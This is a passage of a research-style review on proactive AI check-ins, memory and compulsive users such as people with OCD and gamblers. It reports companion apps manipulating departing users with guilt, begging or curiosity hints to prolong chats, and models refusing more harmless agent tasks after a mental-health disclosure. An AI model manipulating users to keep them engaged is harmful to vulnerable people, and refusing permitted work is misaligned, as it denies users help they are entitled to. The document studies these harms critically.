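Notifications came up often in Occhino-Moede and colleagues' 24 interviews with adults with OCD. One person cleared every unread count each time they looked at their phone. Their wallpaper was a graduation photograph with their parents, and if a notification covered their mother, they had to remove it. Another kept emptying their inbox and checking it again. Others worried more about missing something important than about the clutter, so they read everything.

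These two reactions probably need different solutions. Hiding the unread count might be enough for someone who needs the number gone, but someone who is afraid of missing a message might open the app more often if it stopped notifying them.

Streaks and progress bars turned useful habits into obligations for some people. One person could not stop reading on a Kindle until they had finished 5% of the book, and said this happened only on the Kindle. Another went out for groceries to bring their step count up to its usual level. A third had taken up the meditation app Headspace to calm their thoughts, and built a streak of about 130 days. Some days they did not want to meditate, but they felt that if they missed one they would slip back into their old self. A therapist told them it was fine to miss a day or two. The streak had become an obligation even though the app was meant to help them and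 had done nothing unusual.

Another participant, who had not searched for the topic, began to see videos about a patient who had eaten a lot of a certain food and developed fatty liver disease. The participant liked the same food, and had since spent hours every day researching diets. ChatGPT's Pulse cards, which draw on past chats, could have a similar effect. If a user asked about liver disease one evening, a card about it the next morning would seem helpful, but it would revive a worry that might otherwise have faded.

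Occhino-Moede and colleagues suggest that developers let people gather notifications into a scheduled digest and hide streaks and progress bars. They also suggest that therapists use notifications in treatment, for example by having a patient deliberately delay a reply or break a streak.

The interviews cannot show how common this is, because the participants reported their own diagnoses, most were recruited through OCD organisations, and 14 of the 24 lived in California. They were also talking mainly about ordinary apps. It is unclear whether notifications gave them more compulsions or only redirected existing ones, so that someone who might once have straightened pictures now clears unread counts.

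### Bettors who opted out of marketing

To test whether unprompted messages cause harm, researchers have to stop them for some people and not others. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest anyone has come, a trial with gamblers led from Central Queensland University. Betting companies contact customers by email, text, app notification and phone with special offers or reminders of upcoming matches. Customers can opt out, but many don't.

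The researchers recruited Australians who bet on sport or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to opt out of betting companies' messages. They randomly chose some to opt out with every company they used and send proof, such as a screenshot. The rest kept receiving messages. The analysis covers 227 people, of whom 52% scored as moderate-risk or problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire. For two weeks in August 2023, participants answered a survey every 48 hours about their bets, spending and ten possible harms, such as feeling distressed about betting.

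| Average per person | Messages as usual (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Australian dollars staked over two weeks | 185.50 | 113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms in each 48-hour survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

(The NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* turns these percentages into shares of people, as if 67% of those who opted out had reported fewer harms. They are differences between the averages of the two groups.)

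These are large effects for a few minutes of unsubscribing, but the trial has a serious weakness. The researchers excluded 151 people, about three in five of those assigned to opt out, because they never sent proof that they had done so. The control group had no such requirement. People who unsubscribe from every bookmaker and forward the confirmations may be more organised, or keener to cut down, and might have bet less anyway.

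If opting out had no effect, the whole group assigned to opt out should match the control group. By a rough calculation, that would require the people who sent no proof to have placed about 14 bets each, compared with 9.6 for those who did, which is quite possible. They would also have had to report more than four times as many harms as the people who sent proof, which is harder to believe. However, everyone knew whether they had opted out, and people who had just done something sensible about their gambling may have been more willing to say that they felt fine.

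Rockloff and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. Two weeks is also short, and the gap in the number of bets narrowed during that time, though the gaps in spending and harm did not clearly narrow. The surveys did not cover casinos or lotteries, where people may have spent some of the money instead.

Both groups bet most at weekends, when there were more matches. Opting out of the messages lowered these peaks but did not change their timing, so the messages seem to have strengthened urges that people already had at those times. An assistant that learns when a person usually writes, and sends its check-in then, could have the same effect.

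### How far a betting offer resembles a check-in

A betting offer and an assistant's check-in both arrive on a person's phone without a request, and both may draw on what the company knows about that person. Each lets the person start betting or chatting with one tap. The sender may also gain from a reply, because a company that charges a subscription or shows advertisements has some interest in keeping people active.

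But unlike an assistant's check-ins, betting messages often offer money, and responding to them by betting puts money at risk. According to the NSW Government's summary, inducements such as bonus bets and matched deposits carried the greatest risk of harm among the messages studied in the researchers' wider project. The trial removed offers and plain reminders together, so it cannot show the effect of reminders alone, which most resemble check-ins. The 67% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the harm that check-ins might do, although the trial does make it harder to argue that people can simply ignore messages they don't want.

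The same message can also affect a person differently at different times. Rockloff and colleagues cite interview studies in which gamblers found offers appealing while betting, but aggressive and triggering once they were trying to stop. *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder*, an exploratory study in Norway, found that people's experiences of marketing were closely tied to how they saw their own gambling problem. A company that measures whether users like its check-ins would mostly hear from people who aren't trying to stop.

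The trial's researchers do not report whether opting out helped problem gamblers more than others, although they balanced the two groups by gambling risk before assigning anyone. That comparison could have helped to settle which meaning of "risk multiplier" is right. The review *What is the impact of sports-related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* describes a survey in which people who had been harmed by gambling were significantly more likely to say that direct marketing had led them to spend money they had not planned to. That fits the second meaning, in which vulnerable people's risk grows by a larger factor, but it could also mean that companies send more offers to people who bet heavily.

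An assistant's maker could run a cleaner trial than this one because it controls when check-ins are sent and doesn't need screenshots. It could withhold check-ins from each user on randomly chosen days and compare how often the user repeats a question on days with and without a check-in, but no company has published such a test.

### What companies send now

In July 2025, several outlets covered a Business Insider report on leaked documents from Alignerr, a firm that was helping Meta train chatbots (SiliconANGLE, *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users*, 2025). Users create these chatbots, each with its own character, in Meta's AI Studio. The documents described follow-up messages based on earlier conversations. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* gives the aim as "re-engagement and user retention". In one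 sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers to recommend something for the user's next film night. Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages.

The reported rules are stricter than those for most marketing. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reports that a chatbot may write first only within 14 days after the user starts a conversation, and only if the user has sent it at least five messages. Both that article and heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* report that the chatbot sends no more follow-ups if the user ignores the first.

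That limit is sensible for most people. Someone who doesn't care about films gets one message and never hears from the Maestro again. But the rules give the least protection to people who can't ignore a message, like those described above. A person who has to clear every notification is likely to answer, and a new conversation can make them eligible for another follow-up. A compulsive user can also reach the five-message threshold quickly; Hailey could easily have sent that many about a single email.

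OpenAI's dots have no such published limit. Keverenge reports that they can keep working after the user closes the chat, suggest next steps and carry some of them out. OpenAI presents them as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that dots and their owners text each other through iMessage and RCS, the ordinary messaging systems on phones. A text from a dot can therefore appear in the same list as a text from the man's wife, and muting the ChatGPT app would presumably not silence it. Pulse was easier to contain because it delivered its cards in one daily batch, much like the digest that Occhino-Moede and colleagues recommend.

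A dot can do some checking for the user. For example, OpenAI says a dot can monitor several websites for flats that match a budget. This could spare a compulsive checker from refreshing the pages, or they could start checking whether the dot is still monitoring them.

Meta's own agent, Muse, followed a similar path in September 2026. ABC News reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that it is for people aged 18 and over, and TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* reports that it has appeared among some people's direct messages. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent "proactively helps people meet their goals". For the student training for a half-marathon, whose goal was to eat clean and stay disciplined, this could mean reminders about food on days when she had not thought of asking. Constantin (2026)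 reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. This removes one reason to prolong them, though the company may still want people to use its agent.

Whether an assistant asks users how they feel also matters legally, because some laws use such questions to define a companion product.

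### What companion apps say to people who are leaving

Companion apps can also try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. The app's answer is technically a reply, but the user has asked for nothing except to leave. For someone who struggles to stop, this may be the hardest part of the conversation.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times with each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, counting those that made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or claimed to hold the user back.

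The share of manipulative answers was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; with it, the average is 31%. These rates describe how the apps answered new users in 2025, and the apps may answer people who have used them for a year differently.

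The researchers then tested whether such answers keep people in the conversation longer. Each of 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
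|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaining that she got no answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begging the user to stay because she needs them | 42 | 0.9 |

The number of messages rose as much as fifteenfold, an increase that was so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a polite goodbye. The most effective reply kept people chatting with Jessie for less than a minute and a half longer. That delay is trivial if it happens once, but it may matter for a teenager who has already tried to leave four times that night.

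The hint worked through curiosity. People did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than the control group did, but Jessie had given them an unfinished item, and they wanted to know what the one more thing was. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back, and found that about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. When a companion said it feared being alone, one person told it, "You have been more than enough."

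De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking, but these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A person with harm OCD who already worries about a companion's feelings might react quite differently if it begged them to stay. A further experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five-minute and 15-minute conversations. The hint therefore doesn't need a long relationship to work, but the experiment did not test what a long one would add.

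Market pressure would tend to remove the tactics that users resent, but not the most effective one. In a final experiment, people who read a begging or grabbing reply were much more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The hint that had held people longest caused no such backlash.

### Messages that support recovery

Unprompted contact can also help people stop. The best-known example is A-CHESS, a smartphone app for people recovering from alcohol dependence. Gustafson, McTavish and colleagues (2014), in *A Smartphone Application to Support Recovery From Alcoholism*, randomly assigned 349 patients leaving residential treatment either to usual care or to usual care plus a phone with the app for eight months. Over the eight months and a four-month follow-up, patients with the app reported an average of 1.39 risky drinking days in the previous 30, compared with 2.75 for the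 others.

The app alerted patients when they came near a place where they used to drink. These alerts reminded patients of drinking at a dangerous moment, yet the patients who had the app did better, so what follows a cue evidently matters too. The app also connected patients with counsellors and with one another, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the prompts.

CQUniversity, which ran the marketing trial, has also sent gamblers messages designed to help them. Its *Setting limits makes a difference, but gamblers need more prompts to opt-in* describes a randomised trial of messages about betting limits, with more than 1,200 regular bettors. Over four weeks, 32% of them adopted at least one limit, and those with a severe gambling problem were significantly more likely to do so. The university's *Gamblers prefer upbeat messages that focus on spending less, research finds*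 (2022) reports an earlier five-week trial with more than 2,000 people, in which bettors rated positive tips on controlling their spending as the most helpful. Neither result shows that bettors lost less money. Still, the marketing trial is not good evidence that messages to gamblers are harmful in themselves.

Gupta and colleagues report that the participants who described the trouble with notifications were also interested in technology that could respond to their symptoms in real time. That is understandable, since a therapist is rarely there when the urge comes. But in OCD, reassurance does most to keep the compulsion going just when support feels most welcome.

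The helpful and harmful messages differ less in their technology than in their terms:

| Message | Who decides when it comes | What it asks for | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting offers | The betting company | A bet | When the customer opts out |
| Meta's follow-ups, as reported in 2025 | Meta | A reply that restarts the chat | After one unanswered message, or after 14 days |
| OpenAI's dots | OpenAI's system, within what the owner has set up | Attention, and sometimes approval | No set end |
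| A-CHESS | A treatment programme that the patient has joined | A report on recovery, or caution near a risky place | After eight months, in the trial |
| Prompts about betting limits | Researchers, with the bettor's consent | A limit on the bettor's own betting | After four weeks, in the trial |

The most important of these is probably what the message asks the person to do. Both recovery programmes asked people to do something outside the conversation and would have succeeded if the person no longer needed them, whereas a follow-up from a film character succeeds if the person keeps talking. Consent to a schedule also matters, but it protects someone less when their illness shapes what they want. For example, a woman with anorexia might gladly agree to hourly reminders of her calorie limit.

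Both trials stopped on a fixed date, which is simpler than tapering off. But a taper would be useful for someone with a compulsion, because each longer gap between messages would give them a chance to learn that they can manage without one.

### One check-in, sent in two ways

Take the question "How did leaving the house go this morning?" and suppose that the man with the door receives it from an assistant.

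In the harmful form, the assistant chooses the time. Its memory contains a note that he worries about the lock, and he usually writes at about ten past eight, so it sends the question then. On Tuesday, he has turned the key once and is walking along thinking about a meeting when the message arrives. He tries to picture the key turning and can't, so he asks whether he might have left the door open. The assistant tells him that he is always careful and has surely locked it, and he feels better. The product counts his quick reply as a sign that ten past eight is a good time, so it sends the question again on Wednesday, and by the following week he is waiting at the gate for it.

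In the helpful form, he and his therapist schedule the assistant's question for seven in the evening, long after his walk to the station, so that it can't interrupt him. He reports how many times he went back and how strong the urge was out of ten, and the assistant records both numbers. If he asks whether the door was locked, the assistant reminds him, in words he wrote during a session, that he has decided to practise not knowing. After three weeks the assistant asks only on Fridays, and after two months it stops asking. His therapist goes through the numbers with him, including those from mornings when the urge reached nine but he kept walking and nobody broke in.

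Even with this version, he might come to treat a run of zeros the way the Headspace user treated the 130-day streak, or retype his numbers until they felt right. If he became upset about missing a Friday, his therapist could ask him to miss the next one on purpose.

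## Telling an assistant to remember a diagnosis

The helpful version of the evening check-in drew on what the man with the door had agreed with his therapist. A person with OCD can set up something simpler alone, by telling an assistant about the diagnosis and asking it to withhold reassurance from then on. The user is then relying on memory to make reassurance harder to get, whereas the concern in most of the earlier cases was that memory would make it easier.

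### The standing instruction

In Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, a therapist at the US psychiatric hospital group suggests asking chatbots to remember that a user has OCD, just as they already remember that a user has a new puppy or loves to cook. ChatGPT supplied the wording for a standing instruction, which applies to every later conversation: "I have OCD. Please do not give reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates." If the user asks for reassurance anyway, the assistant should gently steer them towards ERP or tolerating the doubt.

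The therapist compares this to coaching relatives. In treatment, the man's wife might learn to reply that his question sounds like the OCD and that she isn't going to answer it. He and the therapist would agree on this while he was calm, because he won't want that answer when he asks at ten past eight in the morning. With a standing instruction, he tries to make the same agreement with a chatbot.

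The ban on probability estimates is useful because even a cautious-sounding answer like "There's a 99.9% chance you locked it" gives the man a number to reassure himself with and then a 0.1% chance to worry about.

The diagnosis matters because the usual reply to a frightening thought is reasonable for most people but may not be for someone with OCD. The therapist finds that chatbots tend to describe thoughts about harm or sex as normal, assuming that the person asking doesn't have OCD. Hearing this once is good education, but someone with OCD may come back for it every day. The therapist eventually jokes with clients instead, cheerfully agreeing that they are terrible people. That could be cruel to a stranger, so an assistant would have to know a good deal about the user before trying anything similar.

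### Forty questions about one worry

To see what memory adds, suppose the man asks an assistant about his lock 40 times in a month, in eight chats of five questions each. The assistant reassures him the first two times it sees the question. From the third time on, it points out the pattern instead of answering.

If the assistant sees only the current chat, its count restarts each time, so it gives two reassuring answers in each of the month's eight chats, or 16 in all. If it remembers across chats, it gives only two all month.

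| How he asks his 40 questions | Reassuring answers if the assistant sees only the current chat | Reassuring answers if it remembers across chats |
|---|---|---|
| All in one chat | 2 | 2 |
| Eight chats of five questions | 16 | 2 |
| A new chat for every question | 40 | 2 |

Memory therefore matters most for people who start a new chat each time, as those who are ashamed of asking again may well do. It makes no difference to someone who stays in one long chat.

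A standing instruction could do better still, because it applies from the first question. Over eight chats of five questions each, the man would get no reassuring answers if the assistant always followed the instruction, and about four if it slipped one time in ten. With the same rate of slips, an assistant that waits for a third request before it stops reassuring him would give about six with memory and about 18 without it.

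These figures probably overstate how well the assistant would do. In Wang's thesis, models without memory pointed out the reassurance seeking in only 19% to 38% of their replies, and nobody has tested whether they do so reliably by the third request. The example also assumes that the man asks 40 times whatever the assistant replies, but he might give up after a week of refusals or ask his wife instead. A few slips could also have a disproportionate effect, since people often persist longest at things that reward them unpredictably, as gamblers do with slot machines.

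### When the instruction doesn't hold

The therapist warns that users may need to repeat the instruction, because ChatGPT doesn't always retain details. Zaboski and colleagues, who also suggest configuring an assistant to decline reassurance, say that current models comply imperfectly. Forum users in Barkhuff's study reported very different responses to their requests for reassurance. The experiments on memory-induced sycophancy give another reason to doubt that the instruction will work. If the man's profile also notes that he feels better after a short, direct answer, that note conflicts with the instruction, and the model may follow whichever is more agreeable.

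Even if an assistant follows the instruction perfectly, a distressed person can easily get around it by opening a session where the instruction doesn't apply. OpenAI offers an unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT that ignores both memories and custom instructions. Anthropic lets users turn off memory for a single chat. Google says that a Gemini user who dislikes a personalised reply can select "Try without personalization" and get a new one. The man could therefore get an answer within seconds of reading that he had asked the assistant not to give one.

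In the invented example, if he moved two of his eight chats to a mode without memory, his total would rise from 2 reassuring answers to 6. If he asked the ten questions from those two chats in ten separate temporary chats, it would rise to 12. That is still far below 40, so a safeguard he can partly bypass could be worth having. Companies have good privacy reasons to offer these modes and shouldn't remove them, but they could let users choose, while calm, to add a ten-minute wait before one opens.

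Zaboski and colleagues warn that configuring and testing an assistant's settings could itself become a compulsion. The man might ask about the door just to see whether the assistant refuses, and then worry that it didn't refuse firmly enough. If he looks for his instruction in ChatGPT's memory summary, he may not find it even when it is working, because the summary can leave things out, according to OpenAI. A therapist could have him write the instruction once and then not look at it for a month.

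He also has to tell a company about his condition. Zaboski and colleagues advise patients to assume that a commercial service stores whatever they disclose and that clinical confidentiality doesn't cover it. He could disclose less by leaving out the diagnosis and writing only, "If I ask about the same worry again, don't answer it." The assistant would have less information about why he was asking, but it would still have a rule to follow.

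### People who don't know they have OCD

People can't tell an assistant about a disorder they don't know they have, and as many as three-quarters of people with OCD may be undiagnosed. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health answers from language models, accepts that people with OCD and anxiety should avoid using these models for reassurance. But it argues that responsibility shouldn't fall on users alone, because many don't know they have a disorder and others have no therapist to explain why reassurance is a problem. It adds that the wording of a question often makes anxiety clear, so a model could adjust its reply without waiting for the user to disclose a disorder.

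Adjusting to visible anxiety is fairly safe, but guessing a diagnosis from it is not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 of 100,000 users seek reassurance compulsively. A system that flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else would flag 1,800 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so nearly three in four of the people it flags don't have the problem. If the assistant then stored "probably has OCD" for everyone flagged, the kind of fixed label that *MemEvoBench* warns about, the guess could shape its replies for years.

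The assistant doesn't need a diagnosis, though. It could say, "You've asked about this lock four times since Monday, and my answers don't seem to be helping," which the user can check against the chat history. That would be as useful to someone with OCD who has never heard of reassurance seeking as to someone having a bad week. A user with a faulty lock could explain that the locksmith keeps failing to turn up.

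### When a correct diagnosis gets in the way

Knowing about a condition can also make an assistant less willing to help. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested how often models refused to carry out harmless tasks as agents. The models received either no information about the user, a short biography, or the biography with a mental health disclosure added. Some models refused hardly any harmless tasks when they had no information about the user, but three Claude models showed a clear pattern:

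| Model | Refusals with no information | With a biography | With a biography and a mental health disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

For Haiku and Opus, the biography alone caused more than half of the increase, so much of the added caution had nothing to do with mental health. Newer models have since replaced all three. Still, someone who discloses OCD to get less reassurance doesn't expect less help with a spreadsheet.

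An assistant may also bring up the diagnosis where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with several memory systems on 1,700 questions. Some questions were unrelated to the user's stored interests, and others only appeared related. Overall scores, which also covered flattery and repetitive answers, were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. On the unrelated questions, GPT-4o mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory, 78 with a simple search of past conversations, and 38 with the worst of the more elaborate systems. The first score is unsurprising, since a model with no stored facts can hardly misuse them. The gap between the memory systems suggests that a system which builds a fuller picture of the user can be worse at leaving out details that aren't relevant.

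The main concern here is questions that only seem related to the diagnosis. If the man asks whether his front door lock meets his insurer's requirements, he needs an answer. An assistant with his standing instruction could easily mistake the question for the old worry and invite him to tolerate the uncertainty, leaving him unsure whether his insurance would cover a burglary. Hu and colleagues found that these systems usually retrieved some memories even when none were relevant, and that filtering them afterwards gave only limited improvement.

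This mistake could be dangerous when the question is medical. Suppose a woman whose OCD centres on cancer has given her assistant the therapist's instruction. She finds a new lump and asks whether to see a doctor. An assistant that followed the instruction literally would avoid giving a definite answer and steer her towards response prevention. A good clinician would tell her to book an appointment and then decline to discuss the lump again that evening.

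A better instruction might therefore ask the assistant to answer a new medical or practical question once, say plainly when to see a doctor, and decline to answer the same question again unless something has changed. This wording is untested. The exception also leaves a gap, because someone with a compulsion can usually point to a change, as Hailey could each time she edited an email. The woman and her therapist could agree in advance on what counts as a change, such as a new symptom that lasts for two weeks, and exempt urgent symptoms from the rule.

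### When to act on what is remembered

An assistant that stores the right facts still has to judge when to use them. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (November 2026) studies this problem after a user has had a mental health crisis. Researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere, working with three mental health professionals, built 1,584 simulated users from months of chat histories donated by 22 people. The simulated users differed in tone and in how much they knew about health. Each had 60 sessions with an assistant running Gemma 4, whose memory imitated that of commercial products.

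Halfway through, at session 30, most of the simulated users went through a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Some never mentioned it again, while others came back to it up to three times and might be recovering, stuck, torn between hope and hopelessness, or claiming to be fine when they weren't. A third group had no crisis. The study ran 14,256 simulations across the three groups.

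The researchers then compared the assistant's advice with the user's state at that moment. Advice was premature if it pushed long-term plans on someone who still needed to calm down, and lagging if it offered only immediate comfort to someone who was ready for more. They calculated:

premature rate = premature advice / all advice

lag rate = lagging advice / advice given when the user was ready for more

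They also counted the sessions in which the assistant left out support the clinicians expected, such as a follow-up question or a plan for next steps.

| Simulated crisis | Lag rate if the user never returned to it | Lag rate if the user did | Sessions with missing support if the user never returned to it | Sessions with missing support if the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 26% | 21% | 59% | 31% |
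| Self-harm | 19% | 17% | 61% | 38% |
| Severe anxiety | 42% | 26% | 83% | 67% |

The assistant gave plainly bad advice in only about 2% of sessions. Its failures were mostly bad timing and omissions. When users came back to the crisis, the rate of premature advice fell from 21% to 15% and the assistant left out less support, but the changes in lag were too uncertain to count as an improvement. Users who were stuck got premature advice more often than those who were recovering (18% vs. 10%).

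In crisis chats, 7% of the advice was premature, compared with 2% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations, so part of the problem was specific to crises.

The anxiety results are the most relevant to a stored diagnosis. The assistant often kept treating anxious users as if they were still in crisis after they were ready to move on. A note about OCD could do the same to someone who has finished treatment, if it leads the assistant to treat every question as a possible compulsion. A review date in the note would help, just as an end date would have helped the student training for a half-marathon.

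The study doesn't show whether an assistant should mention a diagnosis it remembers. None of the simulated users had OCD, and the main comparisons did not include an assistant without memory. Language models made the judgements, and people checked samples. The simulations can't show whether any real person would have felt better.

Its standard of good support would also need to change for OCD. The clinicians expected the assistant to offer ways of reducing anxiety, which is sensible in a crisis. In ERP, the patient practises letting anxiety stay until it fades by itself, so a breathing exercise used to stop it can work like another compulsion. The missing follow-up would not always be a failure either, because asking the man about the door on a morning when he hasn't thought of it could restart the worry. The researchers themselves ask whether a check-in about a past crisis would prevent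 a relapse or be an unwanted reminder.

### What developers let assistants keep

By default, Claude does not save information about health, such as a user's OCD. Anthropic says that the first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on memory for sensitive topics. After that, Claude notifies the user each time it saves something on such a topic. The change is not retroactive, so the man would have to tell Claude about his OCD again.

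OpenAI says on one help page that it has trained ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user explicitly asks, but on its main memory page it warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. These statements can both be true if the training sometimes fails, or if a summary of past chats includes details the user didn't ask ChatGPT to save. If a user connects their medical records, chats that use those records can also create memories, according to OpenAI's health privacy policy.

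Google says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini tries not to assume things about a user's health unprompted, but will discuss it if asked. A user can also type an instruction into Gemini's settings. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that people under 18, who include teenagers with OCD, can't do this for now.

It is harder to remove a diagnosis than to add one:

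| Product | What the user has to do to remove a remembered diagnosis |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other source, such as a file or a connected app |
| Claude | Delete the memory itself, since deleting the chat leaves it in place, or turn off memory for sensitive topics |
| Gemini | Delete every chat that mentions it, and disconnect any Google app that contains it |

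OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. For most people these steps are a nuisance, but a person who fears exposure could spend an evening on them and still not feel sure that the diagnosis was gone.

None of these rules makes an assistant look for compulsive questions, but OpenAI already looks for other patterns across chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns and for a limited time. They are separate from ordinary memory, and OpenAI says that turning memory off does not stop limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

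The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's tests of risk that built up over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often ChatGPT still misses the danger. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them, which suggests that the system rarely makes ordinary replies worse.

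OpenAI's earlier work with more than 170 mental health experts, described in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also concentrated on distress. Compulsive reassurance seeking often looks calmer. Asking "Is the door locked?" isn't an emergency, even the fortieth time. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions of safety summaries, but not compulsions. Still, the summaries show that a company can keep a narrow, temporary note separate from the user's general profile. A note that someone has asked about the same lock 12 times this week, deleted after a month, could work the same way.

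### Cutting down AI reassurance in steps

Zaboski and colleagues treat the standing instruction as an extra and put more weight on what the patient does. They propose six strategies for people who often seek reassurance from AI. No one has tested whether patients would accept these strategies or whether they work.

The therapist first explains how the chatbot fits into the cycle of doubt and relief, and warns that models tend to agree with the user. The patient then records what led to each question, what they asked and how they felt afterwards. They practise waiting before they ask, and examine beliefs such as "I must be completely certain before deciding". The other two strategies are configuring the assistant and graded response prevention, in which the patient gradually gives up AI reassurance.

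Hailey, who doesn't have OCD but whose questions followed a similar pattern, shows how the graded steps might work. At first she could still use ChatGPT for every email, but she would ask only once, without adding "How about now?" or rewording the question to get a firmer answer. Next she would make small decisions, such as how to sign off, before consulting it, and later without consulting it. She would wait until near the end to send a graduate school a message she hadn't run through ChatGPT. After each step, she and her therapist would compare what she had feared with what happened.

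If ChatGPT stops reassuring her, she may turn to a search engine, a forum or her mother, and Zaboski and colleagues advise planning for this from the start. The Sheppard Pratt therapist, who once spent several anxious nights asking a chatbot about a baby's sleep, offers a check that works with any of these sources. Before typing, the person asks whether the question feels urgent, whether they are trying to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether they are more distressed than curious. Mostly "yes" answers suggest a compulsion. (The check could become a ritual too, but at least it takes only a few seconds.)

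Zaboski and colleagues also warn against taking away help that the patient needs. The same person may use a chatbot both to seek reassurance and to start tasks, translate or organise information. A patient who finishes treatment unable to write an email "has only traded one impairment for another", they argue. Hailey's boss had a good reason to recommend ChatGPT for customer emails, so in treatment she could keep using it to draft them and stop only her requests for a verdict.

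They put these steps before any change of settings partly because memory and custom settings differ between free and paid plans, so a treatment that depended on them would work better for patients who could pay. Products also change, so they advise therapists not to endorse a particular one.

### What people with OCD want from AI

People with OCD have mostly asked for something more modest than an AI therapist. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 24 adults said about AI in treatment, using the same interviews as Gupta and colleagues. Most participants would accept AI as an aid under a clinician's supervision. One thought it could write scripts for ERP exercises because ERP is regimented enough to teach to a machine. Another liked the idea of phone software that learned their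 habits and warned them when they were becoming unwell, but didn't want an AI therapist. A third didn't mind a therapist looking things up with AI, but would dislike getting answers directly from it.

Many of them worried about privacy. One person trusted health care providers to keep information confidential, but didn't know how to extend that trust to AI. Others feared data theft or impersonation, or were uncomfortable confiding in a machine no matter how well it protected their data. Some would probably refuse to store a diagnosis, even as a safeguard.

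The participants also valued reassurance from people. During a flare-up, one found it very reassuring to hear from an expert that the thoughts weren't a sign of insanity. Mokhtar and colleagues point out that reassurance seeking is part of OCD and may have shaped such answers. Patients may want reassurance that doesn't help them, so the therapist would have them agree to the standing instruction when they are well.

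*A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions, not specifically OCD, and had used language models for support. The interviews took place between May and December 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was new and simple, and included only one planned question about AI. Participants had set their own limits, based partly on what they had learned in therapy. They used chatbots for mild or moderate problems and thought them inadequate for crises and trauma. They also took responsibility for protecting their privacy, which led Purohit and Heuer to ask whether companies and regulators should carry more of that responsibility.

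The participants based their limits on how severe a problem was, and they counted intrusive thoughts among the milder problems that a chatbot could help with. For someone with OCD, that rule would allow the questions that the standing instruction is meant to stop.

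## Laws that define companions by memory and unprompted contact

Lawmakers have begun to move some of that responsibility from users to companies. Since November 2025, New York, California and China have brought in rules for AI companions. New York's are the most relevant because its first law defines the products it covers by their memory and unprompted questions.

### What counts as a companion

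New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, applies to systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700. Definitions* (2025) requires that such a system keep information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences to personalise later conversations, ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keep up a continuing dialogue about "matters personal to the user".

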